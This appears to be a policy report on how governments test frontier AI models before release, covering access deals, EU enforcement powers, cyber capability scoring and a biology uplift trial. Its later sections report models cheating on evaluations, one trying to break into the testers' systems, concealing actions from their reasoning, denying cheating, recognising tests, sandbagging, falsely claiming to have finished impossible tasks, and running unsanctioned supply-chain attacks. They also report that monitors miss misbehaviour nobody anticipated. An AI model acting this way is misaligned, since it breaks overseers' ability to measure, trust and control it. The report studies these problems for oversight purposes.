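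The detection model by Bova and colleagues, in which the miss rate is *e*^(−*kd*), gives a rough estimate of how much a shorter testing window could raise the miss rate. Suppose an AI model is dangerous enough that a full test would miss it 20% of the time, and that halving the time halves the test's sensitivity, *k*. The miss rate then rises to the square root of 0.2, or about 45%. The cautious regulator in the earlier worked example gained nothing from a test with a miss rate above about 43%, so the shorter test would be worthless to that regulator. Real tests will not follow the formula exactly. Testers may find most of the problems in the first week, or they may find the hardest ones only after learning how to draw out the model's full abilities.

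**The computing budget.** A model that fails a task in a few attempts may succeed when it can work for much longer. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can lead developers and policymakers to underestimate cyber risks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The institute reports priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, but it still depends on developers because a closed model normally runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and the developer can limit how heavily outsiders use it. A tester with a small allowance may miss capabilities that a well-funded attacker could find by using much more computing power.

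In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute found that outside testers could usually only send prompts to a model through a programming interface and read the answers. They could not examine the training data. This made it hard to judge whether the model might have unexpected dangerous abilities, or whether the developer could have done more to prevent them by filtering the data. Without some knowledge of the data, testers also can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the solution.

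A tester with access to the model's parameters could also train the model a little further to see whether its refusals disappear or a hidden ability emerges, which indicates what a thief could do with a stolen copy. They could study the calculations inside the model for signs of why it gave an answer. Someone who sees only prompts and answers has to find the exact prompt that triggers a dangerous behaviour, and may never think of it. UK AISI's access has probably improved since 2024. It now reports "privileged access" to companies' approaches to development, though this could mean anything from useful conversations with engineers to detailed technical records.

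### How dependence on cooperation can bias the evidence

Even perfect tests can mislead a government if the tested models are safer than the rest. Suppose that developers release 20 frontier models in a year. Careful developers make 15 of them and submit them all for testing, and 4% of these are dangerous. Less careful developers make the other five and submit none, and 30% of these are dangerous. The testers would correctly report a rate of 4%, but the rate across all 20 models would be 10.5%. If restriction is worthwhile above 5%, as in the earlier worked example, a government that assumed the tested models were typical would allow releases it should restrict.

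The error could also run the other way, because leading developers may be both more willing to cooperate and more likely to have built something dangerous. The models that testers see would then be more dangerous than average. A government cannot correct for either possibility without some information about the developers who do not take part. Testers can get this information for open-weight models by downloading a copy, but only after release.

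Dependence can also affect the choice of tests. Many of the evaluators who spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute thought that current practice suited companies better than the public or regulators. Commercial incentives inside large technology companies favoured testing for performance and for problems that might embarrass the company, even when other problems could do more harm to society. Developers could also improve a model's results by training it on the test questions or choosing which evaluations to use. IT Pro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute* quotes Andrew Strait, then an associate director at the institute, as saying of evaluations that policymakers should be "wary about basing policy decisions on them alone".

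These conversations took place in 2024, and many of the complaints concern tests inside companies. UK AISI designs its own tests, so a developer cannot simply choose the questions, but it can make some much harder to answer, for instance by withholding the training data or a version of the model without safeguards.

The pressure on testers is harder to document. An institute that publishes a damaging result or presses for a delay has to ask the same company for its next model a few months later. It also has to consider its own government, whose main defense of the voluntary system is that companies keep cooperating. Staff could respond by softening a conclusion or not asking for something they expect the company to refuse.

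UK AISI's published work gives some reason to doubt that this pressure has silenced it. The institute reported the unsanctioned actions by agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and both companies continued to work with it. The best-documented interruption of its access came from the White House, and there is no sign that an unwelcome finding provoked it. But published reports cannot show which tests the institute chose not to request, so they are much better evidence that its findings are not being suppressed than that it is not avoiding some tests out of caution.

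### The case for voluntary terms

Narayan defends the British system by arguing that it has produced the access Britain wanted. In his account, the government built an institute with enough expertise that companies were willing to work with it without being legally obliged to. He told MPs that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained access before release through legislation. He did not rule out a law, but wanted anyone proposing to change the mechanism to show that the new one would work better.

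Cooperation seems to have improved without a change in British law. In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the pre-release access it had requested to their latest models. Two years later, Narayan said the institute had evaluated all the main recent models from three leading companies.

In an opinion article for CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, Marta Granados Hernández attributes this partly to hiring. She argues that UK AISI helped win the companies' trust by recruiting from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. When Anthropic restricted its first Mythos model, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to assess its safety, and it published an evaluation within a week. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, she adds, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses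 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Granados Hernández was a Google Public Policy Fellow, so she had support from one of the companies that UK AISI tests.

The argument is strongest on speed. An institute could start testing in 2023 with whatever access companies would give it, while legislators would have had to draft and debate a law and define models that were changing every few months. Governments would also need expertise under any law, because officials with a legal right to a model's parameters learn nothing from them without people who can use them.

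Britain's experts and good relations with companies are not a strong reason to delay legislation, because it could keep both and add a legal minimum for developers who refuse to cooperate. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted powers to demand models, training data and documentation, possibly as a condition of doing business in a market of nearly 70 million people. It also wanted regulators to be able to block a release, and argued that testing means little without this power. Testing can still have some value without it, because a developer may choose to act on a bad result.

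A British law would not have settled the September dispute, however. It could have required Anthropic to share Mythos 5.1 before releasing it in Britain, but at the time Anthropic was releasing the model only to American organizations, and the White House was asking it to wait. Such a law works much better when the reluctance comes from the developer than when it comes from the American government.

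### The European Union's power to demand access

The European Union has chosen to compel developers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

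Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the documents it has obtained are not enough to judge whether the provider is complying with the law. The office may also investigate systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including access to source code. It must give reasons and a deadline, and it may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A provider that refuses can be fined.

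These powers address several of the problems that British and American testers face. A developer that offers its model in the EU cannot avoid evaluation by declining to sign an agreement. The Commission can also ask for more access than prompting the model and reading its answers, and it does not risk losing access over an unfavourable report.

But the Act does not require developers to submit each new model for a government test and wait for the result. The grounds in Article 92 suit an investigation of a particular concern better than a routine check before release. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Testing can itself do damage, though. In July 2026, according to eWeek, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet during a cyber evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a digital library for developers.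 The exclusion may limit what the Commission can do about such an incident if the model is unreleased. So the EU has the strongest legal claim to examine a model after release, while UK AISI, which has no legal claim, has often seen models earlier.

### Assessors inside the companies

Governments need some information about developers' own conduct, which outsiders cannot get by testing a model. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced that they are letting outside assessors work inside their companies.

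People working inside a company could find out, for example, whether it monitors the AI agents its own staff use and whether it acts on the problems its tests reveal. Testers with only a finished model and a programming interface could not discover this. Such findings would be direct evidence of whether a developer's voluntary precautions work, which pre-deployment tests mostly cannot provide.

How much a government could rely on such evidence depends on the terms of the testing. A company that can narrow the assessors' scope has some influence over which questions they investigate, even if it cannot dictate their conclusions. A company that can redact or delay a report also affects what the government learns and when.

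Unless a law requires such access, developers can refuse to admit outside assessors. A government could require developers to admit assessors chosen by a public body. This would be the kind of process regulation that Casper and colleagues favour, so the government would not have to decide first which models were dangerous.

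## How a model's dangerous abilities are measured

Once testers have a model, they still need tasks that stand in for the harm they worry about and a way to score the model's attempts. In spring 2026, UK AISI measured the hacking abilities of two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The institute and OpenAI published enough detail for outsiders to follow most of the process, from the choice of tasks to the margins of error.

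### Choosing the tasks

Many of UK AISI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks. The testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system that has a weakness. The model has to find the flag, for example by exploiting a flaw in a website, breaking weak encryption or working out what a compiled program does. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts 71 of these tasks in the institute's suite. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the hardest, which the institute calls expert tasks, typically require at least ten years of human experience.

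A flag makes scoring simple, because the model either submits the right string or doesn't. But each task tests a few skills in isolation, while a real attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges too, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In a range called The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database inside a corporate network. This takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The testers also count the steps completed, so they can distinguish a model that gets stuck early from one that nearly succeeds. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system.

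The difficulty of the tasks limits what a score can reveal. GPT-5.5 solved all of UK AISI's easier cyber tasks, so those tasks can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, suggests that capture-the-flag tests in general may be approaching this point.

### Equipping the model

A language model on its own only produces text, so for The Last Ones, UK AISI connected each model to a program that ran its commands on a virtual machine and returned the output so the model could choose its next step. The machine had some extra cyber tools as well as those in Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to process at once, the program replaced the older part with a summary. The program also reported whether the task was complete,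 so that the model could try something else if it was not.

All of this is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and so is dealing with refusals. OpenAI gave UK AISI two versions of GPT-5.5, one close to the launch version and one that refused fewer cyber requests, according to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model. Refusals can still interfere with a measurement after a developer has switched off its filters. When SecureBio, a non-profit, tested GPT-5.5's knowledge of biology without the filters, the model refused so often on one set of tasks that the analysis was limited.

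OpenAI handled refusals differently on one of its own sets of biology questions. It calculated the score as usual and then again with every refusal counted as a correct answer. The second score is a deliberate worst-case estimate of what the model knows. It is too high if the model would have got some of those answers wrong, but it does not treat a refusal as a lack of knowledge.

Testers never know whether they have drawn out a model's full abilities, because somebody may later find a better prompt or set of tools, or train the model a little further. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound on what its models can do.

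### Repeated runs and margins of error

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at every expert task and ten at The Last Ones. It limited each attempt to 50 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) for an expert task and 100 million for a range.

Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May 2026, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview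 and a higher count for GPT-5.5.

| Model and report | Success rate on expert tasks | The Last Ones completed | Cooling Tower completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 73% | 3 of 10 attempts | No |
| GPT-5.5, April | 66.7% | 1 of 10 attempts | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | – | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, May | – | 3 of 10 attempts | No |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. If a model completes the range three times in ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. Luck alone could explain GPT-5.5's rise from one success to three and Mythos Preview's rise from three to six. But the newer version of Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, so it was probably more capable than the earlier one.

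Failures are equally uncertain evidence of what a model can do. GPT-5.4, the predecessor of GPT-5.5, never completed The Last Ones, but a model that succeeds on one attempt in ten, on average, would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time.

A success rate also depends on how testers count. GPT-5.5 solved an average of 66.7% of the expert tasks in a single attempt, and 90.5% at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is more relevant when an attacker can keep trying at no risk, and the lower when a first failure would alert the victim. OpenAI's own range tests count a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. By that rule, a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would pass 56% of the time.

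UK AISI gave GPT-5.5's score of 90.5% a margin of error of plus or minus 12.9 percentage points, and GPT-5.4's score of 71.4% a margin of plus or minus 19.8. These numbers match what the standard formula for a margin of error would give if there were 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. If so, the difference between the two models comes from four tasks. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the best model it had tested on tasks of this kind, but added that the model's lead was within the margin of error.

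Publishing margins of error is better than common practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about AI benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. But the margins account only for chance, not for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, which could be a much larger source of error.

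### How effort changes the score

Testers can give a model more or less **test-time compute**, the computing power it uses while working on a task. Until late 2025, extra compute rarely changed the results of cyber tests, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from mistakes. In March 2026 *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study UK AISI ran with the security company Irregular, reported that newer models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solvable only with a budget of 10 million to 50 million tokens.

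Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. UK AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. Suppose a government treated a model as dangerous once it succeeded 20% of the time. Testers who stopped at 10 million tokens would measure about 17% and clear a model that they would have flagged at 20 million, where its success rate would be about 23%.

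A score therefore depends on both the model and the effort put into the test. If the success rate is still rising when the token budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on the model's ability, which may be much higher. No model that UK AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so all of them would have failed a test capped at 10 million. In terms of the regulator's example, a small budget raises the miss rate without much reducing false alarms.

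McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, then investigated whether extra effort matters outside hacking. They tested six models, released by OpenAI and Anthropic between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. Each model made ten attempts at every task, with a budget of between 5 million and 30 million tokens and up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model was told whether its answers were right. Another language model ended an attempt if the answers became repetitive.

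The gains varied a lot:

- **Research mathematics.** Going from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the average score by about 12 percentage points, though on only 12 problems.
- **Expert knowledge.** On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million also added about 12 points.
- **Software.** Testers already use large budgets on the two software benchmarks, and going beyond them added only about 1 point on one and 0.3 on the other.
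- **Medicine.** A budget hundreds of times the usual size added 0.3 points on simulated medical conversations.

McFadyen and colleagues also reanalysed earlier cyber results. On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at 100 million. UK AISI thinks extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Results on Humanity's Last Exam fit this explanation, since letting models answer repeatedly added about 25 points when they were told whether they were right, but only 9 when they were not. Hackers get this kind of feedback automatically, because a break-in either works or fails.

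A model that stops improving may not have reached its limit. Some models might keep improving with different tools, or if the testers split the same budget among several fresh attempts. McFadyen and colleagues used deliberately simple methods, so their results are also lower bounds.

Governments can afford to test models with large token budgets. In the March study, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. A criminal group could afford that too, so a low-budget score may not reflect what even a modestly funded attacker could do, and is more useful for estimating the abilities of someone with very little money.

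The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. UK AISI tracks progress by estimating the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It limited every attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old and new models fairly. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later raised the limit to 50 million, which increased the estimated task length for the best models from about 2 hours to 14 and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper. A trend that much steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, although the 4.7-month and 60% estimates cover different periods.

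The trend is steeper because newer models benefit more from extra tokens and longer tasks need more of them. The institute estimates that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where extra tokens would help the newest models most.

The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with the lower limit. UK AISI is running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models.

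Officials who read other organisations' test results often cannot tell how many tokens the model was allowed to use. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of scores on their five benchmarks and found that 42 did not give this limit.

### Cheating

A low budget makes a model look weaker than it is, but cheating can make it look stronger. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported attempts to cheat in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. The institute defines cheating as taking a shortcut that breaks a task's rules or goes outside its scope, without assuming that the model intends to deceive anyone.

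In hacking tasks, the model is supposed to break into something, so it needs clear rules, and its instructions define which system it may attack. Without being prompted, models went beyond these instructions by searching the internet for published solutions, attacking machines other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer.

UK AISI used another language model to look for these attempts to cheat in the full record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false positives, then checked how many known cases it missed. All five models in the analysis tried to cheat. Rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 at 11.4%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not consistently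 cheat more. The institute treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor probably missed some cases.

In one run, the testers set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into UK AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but UK AISI thinks it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

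When asked about their behaviour, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning did not reliably show the cheating either. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

Even when testers catch a model cheating, they have to decide how to score it. METR (2026), a research non-profit, ran into this problem when it estimated the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. Its usual method, which counts cheating as failure, gave about 11 hours. Counting the attempts that involved cheating as successes raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because this removed all the data on several of the longest tasks.

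Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting it as a success gives credit for work the model did not do. METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded, from the general trend in AI progress and other test scores, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models. That conclusion may well be right, but the test scores came from OpenAI, the model's developer.

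Cheating in a cyber test can also be evidence of danger, because real attackers do not have to follow the testers' rules. A model that breaks into the testing software has shown some hacking ability, but this does not establish that it could have broken into the intended target, which is what the score is supposed to measure.

UK AISI's staff read the records of its published capability evaluations by hand to make sure cheating has not inflated the scores. To the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain much of the Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 results, but reviewers cannot rule out a trick they failed to recognise.

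### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, which makes reliable testing before release harder. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, measured evaluation awareness for the GPT-5.5 system card. GPT-5.5 wrote something that indicated at least moderate awareness that its alignment was being tested in 22.1% of samples, compared with 17.3% and 11.7% for early versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex.

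These figures cover only what the models wrote. A model might respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so the true rate could be higher. A falling rate could mean either that models detect these signs less often or that they mention them less often when they do.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does little to undermine a high score on a capability test. If Mythos Preview can take over a simulated network, it has that ability whether or not it recognises the simulation. Awareness is a much bigger problem for tests of propensity, because the testers want to know what a model would do when it believes the consequences are real.

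In November 2025, UK AISI published alignment evaluations of Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In April 2026, it described how it tests whether models would sabotage AI safety research. A model that behaves well in such a test may behave well in general, or only when it detects that it is being tested.

Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss. In September 2026, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This shows that training has not removed the behaviour. It does not show how often Astra would do the same in real use, because a model that recognises a simulation might act less cautiously, knowing that nobody can get hurt.

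Disguising a test is difficult. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite the staff's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

### Deliberate underperformance

Models can also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. This is particularly serious for dangerous-capability tests because it produces the same low score as real inability.

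Apollo gave GPT-5.5 an incentive to score below 50% on a test, and the model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag, or deliberately underperform, on any of Apollo's tests of this kind. But in 52% of the samples with the incentive, its output suggested that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the samples without the incentive. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes the result harder to interpret. The model may have no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised the purpose of the test.

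Each of the earlier OpenAI models that Apollo had put through these tests underperformed on at least one of them, so the possibility is more than theoretical. Unlike a refusal, quietly holding back gives testers no warning that something is missing from the score.

Testers also can't rely on a model's own account of its work. In another of Apollo's tests that OpenAI reports, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have completed an impossible programming task, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, but the result suggests that a model's assurance that it did its best is weak evidence.

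### How testers respond

UK AISI now runs tests at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks, and reports how the results change. It is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point after which extra tokens no longer enable a model to complete new tasks. It is also developing ways to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones, and has released a program called optstop that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough. Larger budgets have revealed abilities that earlier tests missed, but they cannot reveal much about a model that deliberately underperforms.

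Testers catch a wider range of problems when they read the records of each run. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 such records, in which staff looked for refusals, faulty tools and typical ways in which models failed. If a model scores zero because its tools did not work, the score does not show that the model lacks the ability, and testers who see only the score would not know that the tools had failed.

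A single record can run to dozens of pages, so testers use language models to decide which records people should read. These monitors also miss some cases. OpenAI tested the monitor it uses on its internal coding agents with 21 real cases of fairly serious misbehaviour, and the monitor rated them as serious 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then removed individual types of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate misbehaviour nobody had anticipated. The monitor still gave nearly all of the serious cases some kind of warning, but it rated fewer than half of them as serious, the level at which a person would normally review them.

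Checking for cheating also takes time, which testers with a short window before release may not have. UK AISI warns that pressure to move quickly could make it hard to verify results well enough to be highly confident in them.

Testers can also make their test environments more realistic. The AI Security Institute gives its agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and it plans to build ranges with active defenders. Internet access makes a test more informative about real attacks, but it also lets models look up answers and affect people outside the test, as happened in the institute's July 2026 incident.

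OpenAI tried another approach with GPT-5.5 and had it continue real coding sessions from inside the company. A simulator supplied its tools' responses, so the model could not change anything real. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.4 to tell an original session from a simulated one, it was right 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing. In these simulated sessions, GPT-5.5 misbehaved seriously in about 0.01% of cases, the same as GPT-5.4. This is better evidence of how a model behaves at work than an invented scenario would provide, but it applies only to ordinary coding inside OpenAI. A newer model might also notice clues that GPT-5.4 missed.

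Methods for detecting deliberate underperformance are less developed. UK AISI has compared ten of them in what it calls an auditing game. Testers could also give a model the same tasks under different descriptions and compare the scores, although this would miss a model that underperformed equally under every description.

METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testers cannot tell whether this has happened from an ordinary evaluation before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

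## From test scores to harm in the world

Even an accurate test score measures only how well a model does certain tasks. The regulator in the earlier worked example needed to know how likely the model's release was to lead to serious harm, and much else has to happen before a model with a high score harms anyone.

### The links between ability and harm

For someone to cause harm with a model, the model has to be able to help. The person needs access to it and enough skill, time and money to use that help. They often also face obstacles outside the computer, such as obtaining materials and handling them properly, and the target's defences have to fail.

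| Link | What testers can learn before release | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | How well the model does the tasks they set | What it could do with better elicitation |
| Access | How well its current safeguards resist misuse | Who will try to misuse it, and whether the safeguards will change |
| Skill and resources | How much the model helps a sample of volunteers | How skilled, patient and rich real attackers are |
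| Obstacles outside the computer | How volunteers get on in a real laboratory | Whether an attacker could equip one without anyone noticing |
| Defences | How the model fares against a simulated network | How quickly real organisations detect an attack and recover |

Most pre-deployment tests measure a model's abilities, and some check its safeguards. Tests of the other links in the chain to harm are rarer, partly because they need volunteers, laboratories or realistic defenders.

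A made-up example shows how much the untested links matter. Suppose that 100 people a year want to use AI for a particular kind of attack. One in ten gets the model's help, one in ten of those has the skill to use it, and one in ten of those overcomes the practical obstacles. Defences then fail to stop one attempt in five. This gives 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. A new model that doubled the share of people with enough skill would make it one every 25 years. But if the figures for access, practical obstacles and defences could each be three times too high or too low, the first estimate could be anything from one attack every 1,350 years to one every two years, and measuring the model more precisely would not narrow that range.

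Access can change after testers have finished. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Safeguards can change too. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut an earlier Fable model's biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too many harmless requests, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been sensible, but anyone who had tested the safeguards at launch would have needed to test them again.

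Some harms do not need a malicious user. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The risk in such cases depends on the model's propensities and permissions rather than a would-be criminal's skill.

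### A biology trial with 153 novices

Leading models outperform experts on written tests of biological knowledge, laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. Whether this lets a beginner do dangerous laboratory work depends on **uplift**, or how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with the other resources they have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory.

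The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance or written protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

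The tasks modelled reverse genetics, in which a scientist makes a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus of a type widely used in gene therapy. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The difference was not statistically significant, and the interval is wide enough to include both a large hindrance and a large benefit from AI.

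The rest of the data suggests that the models helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished the core tasks, and it therefore deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

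Models with high written scores may have helped beginners so little in the lab because experts write the usual benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than to learn by reading. Between the second and eighth weeks, AI users became less confident in their models, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

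The trial was also too small for such hard tasks. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a regulator considered such a doubling dangerous, the trial's miss rate would be about 64%. Assuming the usual 5% false-alarm rate, the null result would lower the cautious regulator's estimate of the chance of danger in the earlier example from 10% to about 7%, and the regulator would still restrict the model.

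### What an old null result says about new models

The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available partway through. All are now more than a year old. The trial is evidence against claims that mid-2025 models made laboratory work many times easier for beginners, but it gives governments little reassurance about the models of December 2026.

How far the result applies beyond the trial depends on what held the novices back. Part of the problem was the models' mistakes, and newer models probably make fewer of them. Hong and colleagues point to biology-specific systems that have already reduced errors in sequence analysis. People may also get better at asking for help, since their only training in the trial was a four-hour introduction. Physical skill should improve more slowly because better answers do not make anyone more dexterous, although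 better interfaces could help.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials and join the separate steps into one project. The researchers left out or simplified these tasks. But a real attacker could take more than eight weeks, study in the evenings and recruit someone who already knew how to grow cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Bengio and colleagues report that it is still difficult to tell how much material barriers constrain people seeking biological or chemical weapons.

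Repeating the trial with current models would give much better evidence than extrapolating from the old one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need roughly 500 participants, more than three times as many as in 2025. They probably could not complete a trial of that size in the few weeks before a release.

### Anthropic's higher biology threshold

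Developers have to make decisions about new models without waiting for trials like this. Anthropic uses two biology thresholds. The lower one covers help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help with novel kinds. In September 2026, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one.

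Part of the evidence was an exercise in which people, including teams of experts, worked on demanding projects with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. But no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but overestimated how novel its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

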